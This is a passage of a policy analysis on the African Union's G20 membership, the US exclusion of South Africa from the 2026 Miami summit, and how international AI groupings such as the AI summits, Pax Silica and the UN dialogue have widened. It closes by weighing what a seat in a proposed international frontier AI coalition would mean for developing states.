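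The choice of hosts is a better excuse for the AU's lack of influence on G20 texts than its short time as a member. A member can change a paragraph in its first year, and the three-year period for which the AU planned its priorities is nearly over. Brazil and South Africa already wanted much of what the AU wanted, which makes its influence hard to see. The United States shared so few of its aims that even a skilled delegation might have failed.

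In 2023, RUSI's analysts named results that would justify the seat, including progress on climate reparations, on voting rights in the financial institutions and on Africa's voice at the United Nations. By late 2026, sub-Saharan Africa had its extra chair at the IMF but no larger share of the votes, and the Security Council had no permanent African member. Britain takes over the G20 presidency next and, unlike the last three hosts, is neither an obvious ally of the AU's agenda nor openly hostile to it. The Africa Engagement Framework runs until 2030, so the AU can ask Britain to take up one of the items in it.

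## South Africa's exclusion in 2026 and how secure a seat is

When the United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025, it stopped inviting South Africa to meetings and left it off the list for the leaders' summit, due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a Trump family golf resort near Miami. South Africa was a founding member and had just held the presidency. If one host can exclude a founding member, the AU's three-year-old seat may be less permanent than the New Delhi declaration suggested.

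### The American boycott of 2025

The quarrel between the United States and South Africa started well before the Johannesburg summit. South Africa chose "solidarity, equality, sustainability" as the theme of its presidency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called this a euphemism for diversity policies and climate change, and skipped the foreign ministers' meeting. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts the episode in his contribution to *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (Sidiropoulos 2025). In November, President Trump kept the whole US government away from the leaders' summit.

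The other members adopted a declaration anyway. This was a bold step for a group that works by consensus, because it meant treating consensus as agreement among those in the room. Sidiropoulos concludes that a state cannot veto the G20's work by staying away. Lindsay, however, thinks the summit achieved nothing of substance, and he points out that the leaders of Argentina, China, Mexico and Russia also skipped it.

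Both could be right. The leaders' commitments on debt, for example, set no sums or deadlines, so the other members could sign them without American money. A declaration that promised a large new fund would have better tested whether the group can manage without its richest member.

The summit ended with a dispute over who would accept the G20 presidency for the United States. Washington offered to send its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat running its embassy, to receive it from Cyril Ramaphosa. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, refused. According to Nova News, he said that Washington could still send "anyone at the right level", such as a minister or a special envoy. South Africa later handed the presidency to a US embassy official at the South African foreign ministry.

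### Washington's reasons and South Africa's answer

On 26 November, Trump (2025), in *Statement by US President Donald Trump on Truth Social*, announced that South Africa would get no invitation to Miami. He blamed the handover dispute and accused South Africa of a genocide against white people. He also called it "not a country worthy of Membership anywhere". A week later, Rubio (2025), in *America Welcomes a New G20*, gave a longer list of reasons:

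- South Africa's economy had stagnated and was no longer among the world's 20 largest.
- Its government tolerated violence against Afrikaners and confiscated land without compensation.
- It had close relations with Iran and entertained sympathisers of Hamas.
- As G20 host it had ignored American objections to joint texts, blocked American proposals and exposed the identities of American negotiators.

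*Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Naharnet, calls the genocide claim baseless. Violent robberies of white farmers are a tiny part of South Africa's crime, and Black farmers and farmworkers are victims too. A new law allows the state to take unused land without compensation in rare cases, but it does not mention race, and the government has not yet used it to take any land.

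Rubio's point about economic size was better supported, but the founders never required members to be among the twenty largest economies. His complaints about the negotiations are harder to check because members negotiate in private. The foreign policy dispute is real. South Africa is pursuing a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, and Trump has cited the case as evidence of hostility to the United States and its allies.

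The day after Trump's post, South Africa's Presidency replied that the country was a member "in its own name and right" and owed its membership to all the other members, so a single government could not take it away (G20 Research Group, *President Cyril Ramaphosa Notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 Participation*, 2025). Eight months later a South African minister was still saying that the country could not be excluded, according to the headline of Channel Africa's *SA cannot be excluded from G20*. That was a fair description of its membership, but by then South Africa had missed several months of meetings.

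### How a host can shut out a member

The G20 has no charter, so it has no rules for removing a member or protecting its seat. The United States therefore had no procedure for expelling South Africa, and it did not do so. In the UN, by contrast, the Charter lets the General Assembly expel a state only if the Security Council recommends it.

The United States could exclude South Africa without formally expelling it, because the host controls access to the meetings. It held the first sherpa meeting of its presidency in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025 without South Africa. The official G20 website left the country out. In April 2026 South Africa's finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, was in Washington for the IMF and World Bank meetings, but the United States refused to accredit his delegation for the G20 session held alongside them. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami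 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026), he called the year "a holiday from the G20".

The consensus rule did not protect South Africa either, because a member can use its veto only if it is present. In Asheville, for example, South Africa could not object to the paragraph on "streamlining" because it was absent.

The Johannesburg declaration had relied on much the same idea of consensus. In 2025 the members present went ahead without the United States, which had chosen to stay away. Going ahead in 2026 without South Africa, which wanted to attend, is much harder to defend. But a group that has reached consensus without an absent member will find it easier to work without an excluded one.

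The exclusion also broke up the troika, in which South Africa should have helped the United States and Britain prepare the 2026 summit. Sidiropoulos warns that South Africa's absence sets a precedent for later presidencies and casts doubt on the troika's ability to provide continuity.

### Who was on the guest list

| | Invited to Miami | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| G20 members | The other members, including Russia | South Africa |
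| Others | Poland, Nigeria, Kenya, Norway, Singapore, Vietnam, Qatar and several more | Ukraine and the heads of the UN, the IMF and the World Bank |

When Ukraine's president asked why Vladimir Putin had been invited, an adviser to Trump replied that Russia was a member of the G20 and Ukraine was not. Averre (2026) observes in *The Rules of Trump's G20 Depend on Who's Asking* that the rest of the guest list contradicts this explanation. South Africa is a member but was not invited, and many non-members are going. Putin is not expected to attend, and his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, will represent Russia.

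Poland got the best terms of any guest. Rubio promised it a "rightful place in the G20", and it has been able to take part in meetings at every level. This is not formal membership, as Notes from Poland's *US invites Poland to take its rightful place at next year’s G20* (2025) points out. Averre reports that the Trump administration wants to start making Poland a permanent member, which would presumably require the other members' consent, as the AU's admission did. So a host probably can't add a permanent member on its own, even though it can keep an existing one out.

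The invitations to Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, and Kenya's, William Ruto, became public only on 4 December. Both hoped to discuss bilateral business with Trump, according to Africa Intelligence's *Trump extends invitations to Tinubu and Ruto for G20 in Florida* (2026). They were also expected to seek talks on investment and security, according to THISDAYLIVE's *Tinubu, Ruto to Attend G20 Summit in US After Trump Invitation* (2026). There will be more African leaders at the summit as a result, but Trump chose these two, and neither has a mandate to speak for the continent.

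That mandate belongs to the AU's chair, the president of Burundi. In early December it was still unclear whether he had received an invitation or would attend. The AU had taken part in the first sherpa meeting and agreed to the Asheville statement, so Washington had treated it as a member until then.

The United States also did not invite the heads of the IMF, the World Bank and the UN, who usually attend. Fitzgerald and Massoud reported this on 3 December in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). An Al Jazeera article, republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *South Africa, Ukraine, UN* (2026), called it a departure from longstanding practice. Almost every country outside the G20 belongs to all three organisations, so the decision excludes some of the few attendees with any duty to those countries.

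### What the other members did

Several members objected to South Africa's exclusion, but none is known to have stayed away or blocked business over it. Every other member sent a representative to the first sherpa meeting, according to the State Department's list in ANI's *US holds first G20 Sherpa meeting without South Africa* (2025). China's objections in Asheville were about other subjects.

France called South Africa "a full-fledged member" and supported its participation. Germany was the most persistent critic. In July its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, argued that excluding South Africa would shut out an important African voice, according to Haberler's *Almanya, Güney Afrika'nın Aralık ayındaki G20 Zirvesi'ne davet edilmemesini eleştirdi* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz told a conference in Berlin on 21 October that Africa of course belonged at the table and that he was pressing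 for South Africa to be represented in Miami, according to dpa-AFX's *Merz pocht auf Südafrikas Teilnahme am G20-Gipfel* (2026). But Germany was also helping with the summit's programme, and Merz said in the same speech that it had proposed a "growth agenda" to the Americans.

Merz had understandable reasons for doing both. If Germany alone had stayed away, the summit would have gone ahead, and he would have lost a chance to talk to Trump. The United States had also shown how it could punish a government it quarrelled with. It had expelled South Africa's ambassador and begun phasing out its funding for the country's HIV programme, and in November 2026 it announced South Africa's suspension from its main trade programme for Africa. A joint boycott would have put more pressure on Washington, but each government had good reason to wait for the others to move first.

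South Africa did not press the other members to do more. In December 2025 it said it was ready to wait out the United States' year as G20 chair and did not expect others to lobby for it, according to Nigeria's Guardian. When journalists asked its ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, about Merz's appeal, he said South Africa had moved on and was already talking to Britain about 2027. He added that it would attend the G20's business forum in Washington in November, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). The other members' inaction is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it would be if South Africa had asked for a boycott.

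### Russia's removal from the G8

Russia lost its place in a similar group, the G8, in 2014. The G8, which also had no permanent secretariat, was formed when Russia joined the G7 countries in the late 1990s. Russia was due to host the 2014 summit in Sochi, but after it annexed Crimea, the other seven members suspended it and met in Brussels instead. They did not expel Russia, and politicians in several G7 countries later suggested taking it back. It never returned, and in January 2017 it announced that it was leaving permanently.

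Russia in 2014 and South Africa in 2026 each lost their place without a formal expulsion. In 2014 seven governments acted together against the host, whereas in 2026 the host acted alone and others objected. A host's control depends on the other members attending, as Sochi showed, and the G20's other members could have met elsewhere in 2026, as the seven did in Brussels. But economic talks without the United States would have achieved much less than a G7 summit without Russia.

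The grounds for exclusion also differed. Russia had seized part of a neighbouring country, whereas South Africa was excluded over false claims, policy disagreements and a quarrel about protocol. A reason that is easy to check helps members act together and helps outsiders accept the result.

Russia kept its seat in the G20. A larger and more varied membership probably protects a state from collective removal, because governments with different allies would all have to agree to it, but it offers little protection against exclusion by a single host.

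### Can a club take back a seat?

The Stimson Center's *The G20 Fracture* (2026) argues that a G20 seat can be revoked. It says that if a host can decide which members are "worthy" based on their politics, the forum becomes a tool of great-power competition rather than a place for global coordination. It also predicts that other middle powers will notice and that South Africa will rely more on BRICS.

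The argument about hosts is sound, but the article overstates what has happened so far. It describes Poland as formally joining in South Africa's place, although Poland is only a guest. South Africa has also spent the year preparing to return to the G20, which suggests it has not given up on the group.

The opposite reading is that the G20 can outlast one member's hostility. The members adopted a declaration without the United States in 2025. Rubio limited the ban to "our presidency", which lasts a year, so on this reading South Africa has lost one year of meetings out of 27 years of membership. It expects to return under Britain in 2027. Before 2026, the United States had last hosted a G20 summit in 2009.

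South Africa lost more than that on the subjects it cared about. It had just got the G20 to adopt an engagement framework for Africa, and it was absent when the next host dropped the subject. A member that may lose its place after a quarrel with the host also has a reason to stay quiet, even in years when it attends every meeting. This may have affected the AU in Asheville, though there is no direct evidence of it.

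Both readings can be true if some seats are more secure than others. A host that excluded China could hardly negotiate debt relief. When the United States excluded South Africa, it faced some criticism but few other consequences. The AU's position is closer to South Africa's, since it is not a large lender and cannot bind its members. But excluding it would offend 55 governments, which probably gives it more protection than South Africa had.

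Britain can restore South Africa's place by inviting it, but the host after Britain could also exclude a member. A written rule that a host must admit every member would give weaker members more security. South Africa asked for something close to this in November 2025, when it called on the other members to reaffirm that all of them take part "on an equal footing".

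## How international AI groupings have widened so far

Governments have formed several AI groupings since 2023, and most have since added member states or signatories. None of them builds frontier AI jointly, as some proposed international AI projects would. Their record is short, but it allows a rough check on what the G20's history suggested about hosts, inner circles and the value of membership.

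### The G20's own work on AI

The G20 took up AI before most of these groupings existed. At the Osaka summit in June 2019, its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Their ministers had taken these from a recommendation the OECD adopted a month earlier. Argentina and Brazil had already endorsed the OECD's text, but China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not. The G20 thus got six more large countries to back principles issued by a group of mostly rich countries, though the principles are voluntary, so accepting them committed these six to little.

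G20 leaders reaffirmed their AI principles in New Delhi in 2023, in the same declaration that admitted the African Union, and promised a pro-innovation approach to regulation. In 2025 South Africa created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and the Johannesburg summit produced the voluntary AI for Africa Initiative. The United States made new technology one of its three G20 themes for 2026, alongside lighter regulation and affordable energy.

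The emphasis changed with each host. The AU's admission had a much less visible effect, since the one initiative aimed at Africa came in the year an African country held the presidency. The AU's requests on AI in 2026 have produced no known commitment.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no fixed membership. The host invites governments and drafts a declaration, and governments that agree with it sign. Signing gives a government no vote and no right to attend the next summit.

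| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Identify the dangers of the most capable models together |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work towards thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
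| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Cooperate in seven areas, with nothing binding |

The Bletchley signatories included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, ministers went further and said they would work to define the level at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The Seoul statement had about as many signatories, including Mexico and New Zealand but not Brazil, China or Ireland.

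Ten high-income countries and the EU already formed an inner circle, however. Their leaders issued a separate Seoul Declaration, and their governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. Developing countries signed only the ministers' text.

The number of signatories roughly doubled in Paris, and the AU Commission was among them. Severe risks largely dropped out of the text. By New Delhi, the number of signatories had more than tripled from the original total. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, listed aims such as wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, training, and secure and trusted systems. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, but Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

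The text did weaken as the list of signatories grew, at least on dangerous AI, but the newcomers don't seem to have been the main cause. Eight developing countries outside the Gulf had signed the Bletchley text, and most of them also signed the more specific one in Seoul, so they had shown no objection to strong language on risk. The most prominent refusals in Paris came from the United States and Britain. Britain complained that the text dealt too little with national security and was unclear about governance in practice. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The United States had changed presidents three weeks earlier, and France wanted a summit about investment and the public benefits of AI.

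Late endorsers of the New Delhi declaration cannot have weakened it, because the text was already finished. A revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) left the number of participating countries blank, and its opening was nearly the same as that of the final text, which NewsX printed. Early reports gave 88 endorsers. A few days later, the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives 91 countries and organisations.

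India's hope for many signatories could still have weakened the declaration. A host that wants Washington, Beijing and another 80 governments to sign has good reason to leave out anything that one of them might refuse. This is the most plausible way in which including more countries did some damage, though its effect is hard to separate from that of India's own priorities. India wanted a summit about development and access, and as host it could set that agenda. In the G20, too, developing countries got more of what they wanted by hosting summits than by attending them.

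### The safety institutes and the G7's Hiroshima process

The network of AI safety institutes is a useful comparison because its membership has not grown. Germany and Italy, which had backed the idea in Seoul, were no longer listed as members when the network launched in San Francisco in November 2024, but Kenya was. The Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* noted that Kenya was the only African member. The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. When the network met in Seoul in 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute listed the same ten members (UK AISI, 2026). India had set up its own safety institute in 2025 but was not among them.

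The network's purpose still changed. In December 2025 its members made Britain the coordinator and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The better explanation is probably that Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. Widening cannot have been the reason, because no new member had joined.

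The narrower remit may have made agreement easier. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the members agreed on a list of good practices for automated tests of AI systems and a list of open questions. This work is technical and requires little of governments. Kenya is listed as a full member, but nothing in the published results can be traced to it. It is the only African member among ten, much as South Africa was the only African member of the G20 before 2023.

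Through its Hiroshima process, the G7 wrote guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI in 2023, under Japan's presidency. In May 2024 Japan launched a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions to support them. Members could endorse the principles and encourage their companies to follow them, but the G7 had finished the text six months earlier. Developing states in the group therefore had even less say than those that joined the OECD's tax talks in 2016, which could take part in later decisions.

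The process then lost prominence inside the G7 itself. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 officials updated the scheme under which companies report on their compliance. The texts that G7 leaders adopted in Évian a month later dealt with children's online safety and supply chains, and did not mention the process. The supporters' group can hardly have caused this omission, because it had no part in writing the texts. The leaders did invite Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to take part in discussions as partners.

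### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group led by the United States that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. It comes closest to an AI coalition in the sense used here, since it concerns who gets access to the technology and chooses its own members. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded seven signatories at the first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. By August 2026 there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The table shows when 21 of them signed:

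| Date | Signatories | Known terms or projects |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Founders |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | None known |
| February 2026 | India | A separate agreement with the United States |
| April 2026 | The Philippines | A 4,000-acre industrial zone |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama | A customs and ports pilot in Panama |

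The June dates come from Tanner and colleagues, though CiOL (2026), an Indian technology site, had already listed Greece as joining in January. No African country is among the 21.

In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, called the group a "coalition of capable partners" and said he was talking to others with "unique capabilities". This resembles the G7's search for "systemically significant" countries in 1999. In both cases the organisers wanted governments whose help they needed, and they published no criteria that applicants could try to meet. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the complaints that have followed, including that the group centres on the United States and inexplicably leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still considers it well placed to do the job.

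India offered Pax Silica its chip designers, its capacity to process critical minerals and its political weight (Asia Society, 2026). It joined in New Delhi on 20 February, during the AI summit, and also signed a bilateral addendum called the India–U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership, as PIO TV reported in *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*. Relations between India and the United States were also improving after disputes over trade and oil, according to Roy (2026) in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*. India's entry therefore looks more like part of a bargain between two governments than a response to a demand for representation.

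India and the others got little on paper. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says its members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. It includes no voting rule, no procedure for admitting or removing members, and no remedy for a partner that does not get access. The wording seems to have changed once. The December text, as printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, had a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. The copy on the Lithuanian government's website lacks it. Someone may have removed the paragraph to make signing easier for later members, which would be a small concession to them.

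According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Pax Silica held its second summit while the models were unavailable. A member that had joined to get American models had no say in the withdrawal and no enforceable promise of access. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued at the time that the embargo badly damaged Washington's hopes of exporting American AI.

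At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a second text, on "AI opportunity". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to policies that promote growth over strict regulation. Washington wanted governments to regulate less and got 34 of them to agree, so the long list of signatories doesn't mean the text was weak.

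The next agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, had far fewer signatories. Ten members signed it on 15 November at what the State Department called a "founders retreat". According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, promised to protect both jointly, and proposed five working groups.

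The ten were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, the Philippines and the Latin American members did not sign. Fewer governments therefore signed the more detailed commitments. A link between smaller membership and greater detail is more plausible here than in the AI summits, because the organiser was the same and less than five months had passed since the June summit. Governments that already control sensitive technology may find it easier to agree on how to protect it. The others may still sign later.

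For developing states, the two levels matter more than the total of 25. India joined the inner level within nine months because of what it could contribute. The Philippines stayed outside it, although it had offered land for the first industrial zone of its kind. Despite the Philippine government's signature, tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against the planned hub, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, called the ten an "exclusive small circle". China has an obvious interest in saying so, but the description of the membership is accurate.

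### The UN's panel and dialogue

The United Nations included every state from the start. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked for their "full inclusion" in shaping the rules. Iraq's delegate said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but that this did not mean it had given up its priorities, above all help with building capacity.

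Six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine did so because of the expert Russia had nominated.

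In the vote on the tax convention, the G7 and most other rich countries opposed the African states. This time America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries, Newsday reported. A likely reason is that a scientific panel costs rich countries almost nothing, whereas a tax convention could cost them money. The result shows broad support for the UN studying AI, although 72 of the 193 members took no part in the vote. It is much weaker evidence of whether rich states would accept rules written at the UN.

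The dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, so it had not withdrawn entirely. The meeting produced a summary in which the co-chairs noted calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, but it commits nobody to provide them. The panel's own co-chairs had declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence.

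Universal membership did bring up other subjects. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A group that admits many more governments will probably see its agenda move towards capacity building, even if nobody objects to the safety language already in its texts. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and said that a handful of large economies could not decide its governance alone.

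Those economies still have most of the resources needed to develop AI. The panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. It gives developing states another place to discuss AI if they dislike the terms elsewhere. The UN's dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

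At the General Assembly in September, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of frontier AI, which would mainly affect a few American and Chinese companies, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). It did not want countries that already had the technology to use a slowdown to keep others out.

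## What the precedents imply for widening an AI coalition

No governments have yet formed a coalition that jointly builds frontier AI models, but researchers and company heads have published several plans for one. Most of these plans start with rich democracies, or with countries that have chips and researchers, and offer other countries benefits but no votes.

### What the plans offer developing states

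The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The model for the project is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. It would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the chip industry depends on Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Votes would follow ownership:

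| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later members, which would buy their shares | 23% |

A country would be in good standing if it had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. Companies could also buy non-voting shares.

Under the plan, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The founders' 67 per cent of the votes is just enough to meet the first condition, and the 33 per cent left for later members is just too little to block a decision. America's allies among the founders could therefore restrain it on major decisions, but countries that join later could not.

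The 10 per cent for countries in good standing would give them little say. Split among 180 countries, it averages less than 0.06 per cent each, while a board seat requires more than 1 per cent. These countries would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may still be the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision.

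Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects even allies to get less than this in a joint project of the United States, other liberal democracies and Western companies. Consensus, one vote per state and IMF-style weighted voting all risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thinks the United States would probably decide and the others would be "notified or consulted". They could still object, or leave and take their money and chips with them. A poor country that joined later would have the same right to leave, but its departure would worry the United States much less.

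Some developing countries could be co-owners under a different plan. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project of "bridge powers", countries with significant AI talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Countries would qualify by capability rather than wealth, so India and Brazil might be eligible. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has suggested that India pool its money with Brazil, South Korea and France, according to DQ India's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*. Most African countries probably would not qualify, although the blueprint allows for research partners with looser ties.

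Other plans separate building AI from sharing its benefits. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) advised the G7 to launch a frontier AI partnership among "like-minded economies" and, in a separate recommendation, to help the Global South build capacity and share in the benefits. Researchers from Brazil, India and South Africa helped write the paper, so this separation isn't only a rich-country idea.

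In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. He wants it to grow by admitting countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", but he mentions developing countries only as possible recipients of benefits. That month, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind pitched an American-led coalition to G7 leaders over lunch in Évian, but nothing binding came of it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

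Two proposals would include China. OpenAI supported a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop AI from advancing to superhuman levels. Its council would start with those two countries and could add states with significant power or leverage over AI, which few developing states have.

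### How an AI coalition would differ from the G20

The G20 mostly issues texts, so admitting the African Union did not leave less for other members to share. Chips are different, because a chip sent to Nairobi is one that a laboratory in California cannot use. A seat in a coalition that shares out chips would therefore be worth more to a newcomer, and the founders would give up more by granting it. The closest G20 precedent is the IMF voting reform, in which a modest shift in votes took more than five years to come into force. Founders would probably resist sharing chips at least as hard.

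A say over access to AI models could be very valuable. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the United States cut off access to Anthropic's best models less than two weeks after the company announced access to its most advanced one for fifteen partner countries.

The risk of leaks is a better argument for restricting technical access than for restricting votes. Every extra government adds people who might leak or be hacked, which is a reason to include fewer states. A leaked G20 draft is embarrassing, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without permission. Members could still vote without having access to the weights. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States under American security. Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide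 them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed. Under either arrangement, Kenya could vote on when to release a model without holding any part of it.

A coalition might also have to act within days, for example if someone stole a model. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement with fewer parties can respond better, and Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid long consensus procedures. The G20-era evidence on size is mixed. The Basel Committee worked faster after it doubled in size, but the World Bank's directors needed months to reallocate a small share of votes. The Bank may have been slower because votes are scarce in a way that the Committee's rules are not. If so, an AI coalition should expect slow bargaining over chips. It wouldn't need to bargain during an emergency, though, because members could authorise an official in advance to suspend a model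 and then review the decision. New members could still help write the rules for using that power.

The strongest reason to include more states is that a coalition may need outsiders to refrain from rival projects. The G20 could tolerate Kenya's refusal of the tax deal, but a coalition trying to prevent dangerous training could fail if even one country does it or lets a company do it on its soil. A comment on the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* makes the related point that countries that take part in a joint project have less incentive to develop frontier AI themselves.

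Few developing countries could do so anyway. Five American companies will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, and no coalition of middle powers can match that, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The coalition would mainly need restraint from China, perhaps India, and states rich enough to host large data centres, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Barbados may deserve a say because AI will affect it, but the coalition would gain little from its restraint.

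A seat in the coalition would not guarantee restraint either. Most G20 members broke their pledge against trade barriers, and the threat of retaliation under WTO rules probably did more than the pledge to limit the damage. Forethought proposes similar enforcement for AI, with oversight of any training run above 10²⁷ calculations and a ban on AI-related trade with countries that lose their good standing. Such enforcement would matter more than membership if a government were determined to build a rival, but membership might reduce the number of governments that want to build one.

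### The terms of a seat

Countries that join at the founding help write rules that later members find hard to change. Latecomers to the OECD's tax talks had this problem, and later members of Amodei's proposed coalition would too. Founders would have an unusually large advantage under Forethought's plan. Six of the nine would have to consent to major decisions, so any four could block one, however few shares they owned. New Zealand would share in that veto as a founder, while India would not, even if it bought 10 per cent of the project.

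An early invitation would not be enough, since Brazil, India and South Africa joined the tax talks early and still voted for a UN alternative. If the founders don't want to wait for more members, they could leave some rules open, such as how to share computing power, or set a date to renegotiate them. Forethought's draft treaty is meant to be temporary, with permanent arrangements due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then, however, the founders could control AGI, which would leave newcomers little to bargain with.

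Whether a state should have its own seat or share a regional one depends on what the seat is for. The African Union can present a common African position, but it can't make a member state secure a data centre or stop a training run. A coalition that needs such promises would have to get them directly from states such as Kenya or Nigeria. A regional seat is more useful for deciding how to share benefits among many countries, most of which would have too few specialists to attend on their own. The coalition could have both kinds of seat, as the G20 does. France attends alongside the EU, and South Africa normally attends alongside the AU. It would be a mistake to admit one African state and treat it as the continent's representative. South Africa's neighbours never asked it to represent them.

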